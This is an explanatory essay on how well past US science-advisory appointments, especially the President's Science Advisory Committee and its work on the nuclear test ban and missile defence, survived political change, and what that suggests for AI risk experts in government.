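# What earlier science advisers' appointments suggest about AI risk experts in government

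## Kinds of expert appointment and what it means for one to last

Governments give scientists official posts because they have technical knowledge that ministers, presidents and legislators lack. American presidents began to set up advisory boards of scientists in the early 1930s. Later presidents often disbanded these boards and formed new ones when they needed advice again, according to *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), a history by the US Congress's Congressional Research Service. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have given government posts to AI risk researchers, who study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm. Several of these posts are in new testing institutes.

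Earlier appointments suggest how much an AI risk researcher's government post is likely to be worth after the next change of power. That depends on the post's legal form, because some forms are much easier to end than others. It also depends on what counts as lasting, since advisers can keep their jobs long after the government has stopped following their advice.

### The forms of appointment and who can end them

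An expert appointment is a government post or committee seat that someone receives for their technical knowledge. It can be paid or unpaid, permanent or temporary. In the United States, the usual forms are a seat on a presidential or agency committee, the job of heading a body created by Congress, a career civil service job, and a political appointment.

A committee seat is a part-time role for an outsider who keeps a job at a university or a company. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which President Nixon abolished in 1973, had eighteen members, who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*. A fixed term usually gives members very little security, because whoever appointed them can dismiss them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), committee members "serve at the pleasure of the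 appointing or inviting authority" unless a statute, a presidential directive or another founding document provides otherwise. If the committee rests on an executive order (a president's written instruction), any later president can also revoke the order and end every seat. An agency head can do much the same to a committee that the agency set up. WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes a federal committee on long COVID that had never met when its members learned by email in 2025 that the government had terminated it, "effective immediately".

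The head of a statutory body is more secure in one respect, because only the legislature can repeal the act that created the body, and a president cannot abolish it by order. But a president may still be able to remove the head. Congress used to protect the members of some commissions by allowing a president to remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will, with the governors of the Federal Reserve as an exception. It is less clear how far the ruling applies to a body that only gives advice, because the Court declined to define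 the limits of executive power.

A statute also does not guarantee money or staff. Congress can cut a body's budget without repealing the law that created it, and a president can leave its top post empty. Both happened in the 2010s to the White House science office that Congress founded in 1976.

Political appointees have the least job security. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that there are about 4,000 of them. They serve at the president's pleasure, so an expert appointed this way can expect to leave when the president does, if not before. This category overlaps with heads of statutory bodies, since the president nominates many of them.

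Most of the roughly two million federal workers are career officials. Until recently, agencies could fire them only for reasons such as poor performance or misconduct, and had to give them formal notice and a right of appeal. A scientist in a career job could expect to stay when administrations changed, though not necessarily to keep doing the same work. That protection has weakened for senior staff. President Trump ordered a new category of career job without these rights in 2020, President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and Trump reinstated it in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). In June 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 posts into the category, nearly all of them in the senior grade GS-15. Several of these posts involve artificial intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump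 order*.

Eight thousand posts is well under one per cent of the workforce, but the new category is a particular problem for expert advisers because it covers jobs that influence policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government interprets that phrase to include work with unpublished regulations and proposals. An expert whom an agency hires to shape policy is therefore more likely to fall into the category than one who runs a laboratory test. Opponents' lawsuits against the category were pending when the June order came out, and the courts have yet to settle the matter. In October 2026 a federal trial judge, Jesse Furman, rejected a broader claim that the president's constitutional powers allow him to fire career staff regardless of civil service law (Wagner 2026, *Judge*).

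### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most committees of outside advisers to the US government. Congress passed it in 1972, two years after a House committee found that such groups were multiplying without common rules. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), it generally applies to a group that the president or an agency sets up or controls to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. The Act does not cover a group made up wholly of government staff, or a government laboratory or testing institute when its own employees do the work, so its rules on openness and its expiry date for committees do not apply to them.

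Under the Act, the membership of covered committees should be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" (U.S. Code, *Federal Advisory Committees*, 2022), and whoever appoints the members should not improperly influence their advice. Meetings must be open to the public, with advance notice and detailed minutes. The president or the agency head can close part of a meeting, but must give the reasons in writing.

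Under the Act, a committee also ends two years after its creation unless the president or the responsible official renews it, or the law that created it provides otherwise. Each renewal lasts at most two years. In practice, presidents renew committees in batches. A 2025 order extended 22 of them to September 30, 2027, and replaced a similar order from September 2023, according to Akin's *Continuance Of Certain Federal Advisory Committees (Trump EO Tracker)* (2025). A president's term is four years and a committee's charter runs for two, so a new president can let any committee that exists only by presidential order expire.

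Under the current rules in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), which the government rewrote in December 2025, a hostile president or agency head can also terminate a committee early after deciding that it has fulfilled its purpose or no longer serves it. Agency heads can close a committee at their own discretion if a statute merely permits it or the agency created it under its own general powers, but not if a statute requires it or a president has ordered it. Of the 1,021 committees that existed in the 2023 fiscal year, Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 58 per cent as required by statute and 3 per cent as required by presidential directive, which leaves roughly two in five at the discretion of an agency head.

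In 2017, White House aides ordered the closure of a panel of historians that advises the State Department on publishing diplomatic records. They backed down after the department pointed out that Congress had created the panel by statute, according to Reuters' *Under Trump, expert advisory panels on the decline*.

A statute does little to protect a committee from neglect, though. Under the Act, a committee can meet only if a federal official calls or approves the meeting, and an official must be present throughout. An agency that doesn't want advice can therefore keep the committee but call no meetings. Reuters found a roughly similar case at the State Department, where an arms control board had not met since November 2016, although its charter called for four meetings a year. A spokeswoman still described the board as active.

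### What it means to survive a political shift

If nobody has had a reason to end a post, its survival is weak evidence that it is secure. Whether it survives a political shift is better evidence, and there are two kinds of shift.

One kind is a change of party control in the branch that appoints the expert. For an adviser to the president, that means a new party in the White House. For an adviser to Congress, it means a new majority there, whoever is president. The other kind is an open break between the experts and the leader they serve, which can come at any time. The two should be counted separately because a careful adviser may avoid a public quarrel with a president but has no say over when the president's party loses. Counting only elections would also miss the events of 1973, when the committee ended under a president who had already been in office for four years.

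Survival then has three tests:

- **The person:** is the expert still in post a year after the shift?
- **The body:** does it still exist, with its functions and its budget?
- **The policy:** is the measure that the expert or the body advised still in force?

An expert can lose a post while the committee they chaired and the policy it recommended both survive. Suppose a president sets up a committee on AI testing by executive order and names a computer scientist to chair it. The committee recommends that companies report dangerous test results to the government, and an agency turns the recommendation into a binding regulation. Then the other party wins the White House. The new president dismisses the chair within a week, fills the committee with industry executives and renews its charter on the same terms and budget. The regulation stays because companies have built their procedures around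 it and nobody presses for repeal.

Suppose instead that the scientist had been a career official who ran the committee's staff. A year after the election, she still has the same job and salary, but the president has let the committee lapse and the agency has withdrawn the regulation. If we judged success by counting the experts who kept their jobs, only this second case would qualify, even though the first was better for the reporting of dangerous results.

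A committee can outlast its members' appointments. NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* (2025) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of two science panels in January 2025, under a Republican president, and that a Democratic administration had replaced members of the same panels in 2021. Each administration said it was repairing damage the other party had done to the advice. The panels, which date from the 1970s, continued, and the agency said it would seek nominations to refill them.

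The tests are crude, so the reason for each result matters as much as the result. Someone who leaves for a better job fails the first test, just like someone the president fires. A committee that keeps its name, remit and money passes the second even if its new members give the opposite advice, as those in the invented example might. The third depends heavily on the legal form of the measure, which the adviser may not have chosen. A later president can revoke an executive order without Congress, whereas a statute stands until Congress changes it.

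### Holding a post and causing a policy

An adviser's influence is much harder to establish than their tenure, which follows from the dates of appointment and departure. When a president adopts a measure that a committee recommended, the recommendation may have changed the president's mind, or the president may have wanted the measure already. Leaders also tend to choose advisers whose views suit them, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either persuaded the other. In the invented example, if the first president had campaigned on a reporting rule and picked the scientist because she favoured one, the regulation would probably have come without her.

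Under the U.S. Code, advisory committees only advise, and the president or another federal officer decides, so the official record of a decision may not show whether the advice influenced it. When a presidential committee submits a public report to the president, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government proposes to do about it, or why it will do nothing. This reply helps historians, but even a full one gives only the government's stated reasons, and a president has an incentive to say that a decision followed respected scientists' advice when it rested on something else.

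Private advice is harder still to trace. The Congressional Research Service explains that a president's science adviser often also holds the title of assistant to the president, and in that role can advise confidentially and may decline to testify before Congress. The same history finds that the influence of White House science bodies has varied with the president, the director and the rapport between them. An adviser's most influential conversations may therefore be the least documented.

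Advisers can also have influence without producing a policy. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, one purpose of the president's science advisers before 1973 was to check the sometimes self-serving proposals that agencies sent to the White House. An adviser who talks a president out of a bad weapons programme has achieved something, but has left no policy that anyone could track to see whether it lasted.

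For some decisions, there is better evidence of an adviser's influence. It is persuasive when a leader was on record against a measure before receiving the advice, or when the final text contains a technical detail that only the advisers had proposed. It is weaker when several agencies were urging the same course. Without such evidence, a policy that outlasts its adviser shows only that the policy was durable, and the adviser may have had little to do with it.

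## The President's Science Advisory Committee and the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1965

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised American presidents from 1957 to 1973 and is best known for its work on a ban on nuclear weapons tests. The ban is a good case for judging how much influence advisers have, because President Eisenhower wanted one before the committee existed, and scientists as eminent as its members were telling him it would be a mistake.

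### How the committee reached the White House

President Truman set up the committee's forerunner, the Science Advisory Committee, in 1951. He put it in the Office of Defense Mobilization, several layers of bureaucracy below him, and rarely consulted it. The committee rarely volunteered advice either, according to the historian Alex Roland's introduction to Lester (1986), *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961*. Rigden (2007) recounts in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that the members came close to resigning together but decided to see whether the next president would make better use of them.

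Eisenhower consulted the committee only occasionally at first. His meeting with it in March 1954 led to a 42-man study under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who later served on PSAC twice, writes in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that the study originated the U-2 spy plane and the first American reconnaissance satellites.

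The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later Eisenhower called in the committee and asked whether American science was falling behind. Its chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, had been his friend since Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. Rabi urged him to appoint a science adviser, Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser, and Eisenhower agreed to both. In November he appointed Killian as his adviser and moved the committee into the White House.

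The committee's membership changed much less than its place in government. The Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* names 17 members for 1957, and at least ten of them are also on the Network's list for the old committee. Several were professors of physics or chemistry, and others ran universities or research institutions. The National Library of Medicine's *President's Science Advisory Committee Members* (1958) also lists the president of Polaroid and vice-presidents of Shell and Bell Telephone Laboratories. Truman had ignored many of the people Eisenhower now consulted on his most secret programmes.

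Panels did most of PSAC's work. Garwin describes about a dozen at any time, each with ten to fifteen members, of whom usually only one or two sat on PSAC itself. All PSAC members had high-level security clearances. A panel studied a question and wrote a report, the full committee discussed it at a monthly meeting, and the science adviser took the result to the president or a department. A panel's advice could reach the president within days. In May 1959 the committee compiled a secret list of its 37 major actions to date (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). The list shows that the missile panel gave Killian a plan for ballistic missiles on 4 March 1958, that Eisenhower had it on 8 March, and that Killian and the panel's chairman, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, discussed it with him on 10 March.

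Killian and then Kistiakowsky served as both science adviser and PSAC chairman, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer, took over under President Kennedy in 1961. Kennedy consulted Wiesner often but preferred talking to individuals to reading committee papers. The committee's influence therefore depended heavily on its chairman's relationship with the president, and other White House staff could easily overlook it. In a 1969 letter, Garwin complained that Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the national security adviser, had not known PSAC existed. Three of its panels had been working on the war at the time.

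Roland writes that Eisenhower wanted these advisers to help him restrain what he called "the delta of power": the armed services, Congress and the defence industry. The services competed for missile programmes and had their own scientific boards, so much of the technical advice he received came from people with a stake in his decisions. On nuclear tests, his main advisers were Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency that built the weapons), and two physicists from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. When he raised a test ban with the three of them in June 1955, he heard only objections, including Teller's claim that stopping the tests would be "a crime against humanity".

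PSAC gave President Eisenhower a second opinion on military programmes. In February 1958 one of its panels concluded that engineers could not yet build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements. Its missile panel advised him to keep the Thor missile and end the similar Jupiter programme, but the government later deployed both.

### The 1958 case for a test ban

Fallout had made nuclear testing a political problem. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. By 1957 a test ban was one of Eisenhower's main goals. Garwin writes that Eisenhower had first sought a worldwide halt to testing in 1954 but could not persuade his own administration.

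In January 1958 a PSAC panel proposed studies of what each superpower would lose if testing stopped, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. Eisenhower ordered the studies. Hans Bethe, a physicist and PSAC member, led a working group that also included the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the CIA. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report the group's main technical finding that 24 inspection stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons (1,000 to 2,000 tons of TNT).

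The working group made no recommendation, according to the 1959 list by the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). PSAC itself recommended a ban after meeting at an air base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. It argued that the United States was ahead in weapons design, that a ban would preserve the lead for at least several years, and that the country could not keep it any other way. One member voted against. According to Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, objected that the question was beyond scientists' competence. Wiesner told York privately that he was right, but that nobody else was an expert on arms control either.

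Teller mainly criticized Bethe's group for ignoring deliberate cheating. Opponents also pointed out that the group had weighed the political effects of a ban even though it included no diplomats or political scientists. Both complaints were fair. The group also had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier in September 1957.

PSAC's influence at this stage is easy to overstate. Wang writes that Eisenhower started the government towards a treaty by accepting the committee's recommendation, but it came too late to prompt his offer of talks between American and Soviet technical experts. Eisenhower made that offer on 8 April, the day the Puerto Rico meeting began. Bethe's report, which had gone to the National Security Council on 28 March, could have encouraged him. He also had other reasons, since Britain had suggested technical talks in 1957,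 and on 31 March the Soviet Union had announced that it would stop testing if the West did the same. The committee's more plausible contribution was to give a president who already wanted a ban a national security argument for it, from scientists whose standing matched Teller's.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to decide whether a control system could detect secret nuclear tests. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the American delegation. It also included Robert Bacher, another PSAC member, and Ernest Lawrence, until he fell ill. The only American diplomats there were junior observers, whereas the Soviet delegation included a senior foreign ministry official.

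The experts quickly agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder to identify, because a deep explosion releases no debris and leaves only seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down at distant stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement should be upwards at every station, while an earthquake should cause a downward first movement at some of them. The method needs a clear signal at several stations, so the size of the network determined how small a test could be identified.

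The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He expected this system to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, and inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. Estimates of the number of visits ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

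The conference adopted Penney's plan and concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible (quoted in Physics Today). It left open whether the Soviet Union could veto an inspection. Teller and other critics thought that the Americans had understated the system's limits and handed Moscow a propaganda victory. Teller compared secret testing to bootlegging and wrote that the bootlegger has a great advantage over the police.

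On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations on 31 October and to stop testing for a year once they began. The scientists' influence is clearer here than in April. In his statement, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, he proposed a control system "on the basis of the experts' report" and stressed that Soviet experts had agreed with it. He already wanted a ban, but he could now point to a monitoring plan that both sides' scientists had endorsed. The three nuclear powers rushed through large test series before the talks opened. An informal moratorium then lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

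### The dispute over underground explosions

The agreement on monitoring broke down within months. Data from Hardtack II, a new series of underground tests the United States carried out in October 1958, suggested that the Geneva system would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. PSAC released the finding through the White House on 5 January 1959, even though the finding weakened the case for the ban the committee had recommended.

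Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. He estimated that 100 to 500 of these would occur in the Soviet Union and China. If he was right, inspectors could never check more than a fraction of the suspicious events.

Richards and Zavales use later data to show that Romney was badly wrong. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number in the two countries was about zero. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He also thought that a network like Penney's could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5, but even a sparser network can detect them down to 3 to 3.5.

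Another error came from estimating the size of a bomb from its seismic signal. Romney apparently used the formula *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the explosive yield in kilotons. By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 means about 19 kilotons. Seismologists later arrived at *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for the Nevada test site, which gives about 10 kilotons for the same magnitude, and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the main Soviet site, which gives only 2.5 kilotons. The strength of the signal depends on the rock around the bomb and the rock the waves travel through, and in 1959 nobody had the data to allow for either.

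The other new problem was cheating. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Killian asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner, a former PSAC member, to examine the problem. The panel thought a factor of about ten was more likely. American experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported Latter's theory, but with a factor below 300. Bethe, who favoured a ban, joined Latter in presenting the theory to the Soviet delegation in Geneva. The Soviets were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

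Teller was therefore right that the first studies had missed a real way to cheat, but the method was harder to carry out than it had seemed in theory. In 1962 the United States planned to build a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started to build the cavity, even though it didn't need to keep the project secret.

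Berkner's panel also recommended much more money for seismology, and the government provided it. American spending on basic research in the field had been about $0.7 million a year, and the panel proposed about $18 million. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose records helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

### From a comprehensive ban to a limited treaty

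Eisenhower kept looking for a ban he could defend at home. In April 1959 he proposed to prohibit only tests in the atmosphere and the ocean, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. In February 1960 Eisenhower offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 as well, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. A month later the Soviets accepted the threshold but not the quota, and asked for a moratorium on smaller tests. Because the two countries' test sites differed, the threshold would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than the United States, though neither side knew it.

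In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, the spy plane that Killian's study had originated, and the negotiations lost momentum. By then the committee had changed its mind about what technical advice could achieve. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who led American scientists in talks on detecting tests in space, noticed that Soviet scientists always judged monitoring to be easier than American scientists did. Each side's judgment suited its own government. In July PSAC told Eisenhower that the United States would have to make "a purely political decision" about a ban. Eisenhower left office in January 1961 without a ban.

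Kennedy, a Democrat, wanted a comprehensive ban, as Eisenhower had. He replaced the head of the Atomic Energy Commission with Glenn Seaborg, a PSAC member who was more favourable to the idea. Better data also helped the scientific case for a ban. In 1962 American researchers cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and they expected only 10 to 15 of those to remain unidentified. The United States also reduced the number of inspections it demanded from 20 a year to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three.

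Closing this seemingly small gap might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive test ban. In January 1963 Teller told a group of Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive treaty would probably have lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate, even with an agreed number of inspections.

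On 2 July Khrushchev offered a ban that left out underground tests and dropped his earlier demand for a moratorium on them. Negotiators in Moscow completed the text in ten days and initialled it on 25 July 1963. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls the Limited Test Ban Treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any other test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no inspections or control posts, because each side could rely on its own instruments.

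The treaty did not ban underground tests, even after five years of technical argument about them. Wang reports that historians generally credit the treaty to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, rather than to any technical breakthrough. The timing supports this, because what the two governments signed in 1963 was close to what Eisenhower had offered in 1959, when experts already thought they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the sea. Fallout from the large test series of 1961 and 1962 had also increased public support for a ban.

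The advisers still influenced some of the terms. Panofsky believed that the ban on tests in space rested "heavily" on the technical talks of 1959. Kennedy spoke of the "vague fears" surrounding a test ban, and Wang thinks the scientists' most important contribution may have been to reduce them. That seems plausible but is hard to verify.

The treaty has no expiry date and is still in force. It ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, but it did little to slow weapons development, and slowing it had been a large part of PSAC's case for a ban. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The comprehensive ban therefore failed partly because technical estimates were much too pessimistic. Governments agreed on the text of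 a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

### Space, pesticides and pollution

PSAC succeeded more quickly with the American space programme. In March 1958 its space panel, under the physicist Edward Purcell, recommended a new civilian agency built on an existing research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on that basis the same year. Eisenhower already wanted to keep the military from dominating space, so the committee contributed most clearly to the agency's design. NASA still exists, and so does the Stanford particle accelerator laboratory, which Eisenhower approved in 1959 on the advice of a joint panel of PSAC and the Atomic Energy Commission.

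The committee lost the argument over sending people to the Moon. In late 1960 one of its panels concluded that science alone could not justify the cost of human spaceflight. Eisenhower, who had little interest in a race to the Moon, readily agreed. In January 1961 Wiesner warned Kennedy against putting too much emphasis on astronauts. In April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and in May Kennedy asked Congress to fund a landing by the end of the decade. He was motivated more by national prestige than by research, and the scientists had no special authority on prestige. Wiesner kept his job, and Kennedy continued to consult him.

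In the 1960s the committee also turned to the environment. Garwin recalls photocopying Rachel Carson's *New Yorker* articles on pesticides and handing them out at a PSAC session. Carson, a marine biologist, published them as the book *Silent Spring* in 1962. The committee's 1963 report, *Use of Pesticides*, largely supported her and recommended that the government aim to eliminate the use of long-lasting toxic pesticides. In 1972 a new US environmental agency banned nearly all uses of the best known of these, DDT, and the ban still stands. The decision came nine years after the report and followed long litigation, so the report was at most one of several causes.

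John Tukey, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the panel behind the 1965 report *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. The report projected that burning coal, oil and gas would increase carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about a quarter by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. It suggested research into deliberate countermeasures, such as spreading reflective particles over the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel. This early official warning produced no lasting measure, and American climate policy came much later.

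### How long members served

The Physics History Network list records 80 periods of committee membership by 75 people, five of whom served twice. The median gap between a member's first and last listed year is three years, which fits a single full term because the list gives only calendar years. The Harvard Crimson's *Eisenhower Appoints Brooks to Science Advisory* reports that the six members named in early 1960 had four-year terms ending on 31 December 1963, and a term like that appears on the list as 1960 to 1963. Only six periods span more than four years, and three of those belong to men who chaired the committee.

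Members often outlasted the president who had appointed them. The list has 17 members for 1960, Eisenhower's last full year, and 11 of them were still there in 1962, about a year after the Democrats took over. At least one of the other six, Seaborg, left for a more powerful post at the Atomic Energy Commission. Purcell also left but returned in 1962. After the next change of party, when Richard Nixon succeeded Lyndon Johnson in January 1969, ten of the 17 members from 1968 were still on the list in 1970. The science adviser was less secure, and both new presidents chose their own. Even so, Kistiakowsky, who had run the committee for Eisenhower, remained an ordinary member under a Democratic president until 1963.

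## Why Nixon abolished the committee in 1973

PSAC had survived two changes of the party in the White House, but Richard Nixon abolished it after winning re-election in November 1972. By then the committee had been losing influence for almost a decade, and current and former members had publicly opposed two of Nixon's favoured programmes, a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner.

### Quarrels with Johnson

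Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, had been arguing with the science advisers since the 1950s. As a senator he criticised Eisenhower for refusing to build a missile defence. As vice-president he pushed for the Moon programme, which most of the advisers opposed. He also wanted an American airliner that could fly at three times the speed of sound, whereas Wiesner preferred to join Britain and France in building a slower one. In a conversation that The Harvard Crimson printed in January 1972, Kistiakowsky said he thought Johnson had seen the scientific community as against him, and Wiesner agreed that it had been.

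Johnson's science adviser, the chemist Donald Hornig, had almost no access to him, according to *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memo for one of President Ford's aides. Hornig wrote such long memos that Johnson's staff had to attach short notes explaining them. He also tried to protect basic research from the budget cuts that paid for the Vietnam War, and Johnson was furious at programmes he thought would help "draft dodgers" hide in graduate schools. Kistiakowsky then ended his long-standing work for the Defense Department in protest at the war. Simmons relied partly on unnamed insiders, so the details may be unreliable, but Wiesner also remembered Vietnam as the worst source of tension.

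Johnson nevertheless kept the committee. It produced some of its best long-range studies in these years, but they had little effect on policy.

### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and destroys them with interceptor missiles. Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy one after their science advisers told them the technology was inadequate. By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and the American military chiefs were campaigning publicly for one. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, opposed it. He brought the past and present science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see Johnson, and all of them except John Foster, then the research director, told the president not to go ahead.

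Johnson was not persuaded. Nixon was preparing to run for president and had threatened to make missile defence an election issue. On 18 September, McNamara announced a limited system called Sentinel, meant to stop a small Chinese attack. He said the seven scientists opposed a larger defence against the Soviet Union. According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, a history critical of the government's use of experts, he did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the smaller system.

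Sentinel had two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would destroy warheads above the atmosphere, at heights of up to 100 miles, so it could protect a large area. But light decoys travel alongside a warhead in space, and radar may be unable to distinguish them from it. Sprint could intercept a warhead after air drag had stripped the decoys away, but by then the warhead was so close that each battery could protect only a small area. Defending the roughly 200 largest American cities with Sprint would have taken an impractical number of missiles.

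In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, both former PSAC members by then, explained this weakness to the public in *Scientific American*. They argued that even China could defeat Sentinel cheaply, by sending decoys or clouds of fine metal wire along with its warheads, or by setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind the radars. The advisers had already been making this technical case to presidents in private.

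People living near the proposed sites also objected, because most were close to big cities and might attract a Soviet attack. Nixon halted Sentinel soon after taking office. On 14 March 1969 he replaced it with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would mainly protect the underground silos of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles. Three days earlier, his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had passed on PSAC's doubts and told him that the system "can't really do the job" (Spinardi 2010, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, citing the Nixon archives).

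Nixon already knew the system's limits. On 5 March Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had warned him that it would work only against accidental launches, early Chinese missiles, surprise attacks on bombers and very limited attacks on Minuteman. Both men still thought it worth having, because they wanted to match Soviet weapons and did not want to give up a weapon without getting something in return. This was a political and strategic judgment, on which PSAC had less authority than on radar.

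The committee's most detailed criticism stayed secret. In December 1969 the physicist Sidney Drell, who chaired PSAC's Strategic Military Panel, wrote to DuBridge about the planned defence of Minuteman. The Soviet Union then had about 240 warheads that could destroy a silo. The Army's analysts assumed that it would have 1,500 by 1974, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the Soviet Union spread these warheads evenly over the 1,000 Minuteman silos, half the silos would face two warheads each and half would face one. The expected number of surviving missiles would be:

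500 × 0.1² + 500 × 0.1 = 5 + 50 = 55

The panel's target was 300 survivors, and the first phase of Safeguard would save at most 20 extra missiles.

Drell's panel concluded that defending missile silos could not by itself justify another $1 billion for Safeguard in the next budget. But it thought a different system, with more and smaller radars, might be worth building. Against a Soviet force of 3,000 warheads, such a system might cost as little as 35 to 50 per cent of the price of expanding Safeguard, though the panel warned that the estimates depended on uncertain computer costs.

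When Laurence Lynn, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, passed him the letter, he noted that the panel had relied almost entirely on briefings from the Army's missile defence agency, which wanted money for a replacement system (Lynn 1970, *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*). He warned that he expected the Army's doubts to leak and help Safeguard's opponents. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House in April 1970 that Safeguard would contribute very little to its military missions. PSAC's opinion was therefore not peculiar to liberal professors, though some in the administration suspected it was, and Nixon could have heard the same criticism without PSAC.

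### What became of Safeguard

Safeguard came close to defeat in Congress. From March 1969 Killian, Kistiakowsky and other former advisers testified against missile defence, giving opposing technical arguments to senators who had usually heard only from the Pentagon. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on a vote to stop the programme, and Vice-President Agnew's casting vote saved it. Congress later approved only sites that protected Minuteman silos, and the Senate would not endorse a site to defend Washington.

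On 26 May 1972 Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, which allowed each country two sites. A 1974 agreement cut this to one. The United States finished its only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in September 1975. Within days the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976. The system had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

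Nixon later claimed that he had always meant Safeguard as a bargaining chip. If so, the scientists had little to do with the treaty. Spinardi found no conclusive evidence either way but doubts that this was the whole story, because Nixon also pressed for a defence of the population, the part that Congress was least likely to fund. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the talks, thought the fight in Congress had convinced Nixon that political support for missile defence would not last and made him more willing to trade it away. Garthoff's account seems more likely. If he was right, the scientists had more influence through their public testimony than through their secret advice, which Nixon had rejected.

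Even their testimony was only one of several causes. Suburban protesters had turned Congress against Sentinel before Nixon took office, the Army was losing interest, and the Soviet Union was willing to negotiate. The treaty also weakened the case for Safeguard, because a single site could no longer grow into a national defence.

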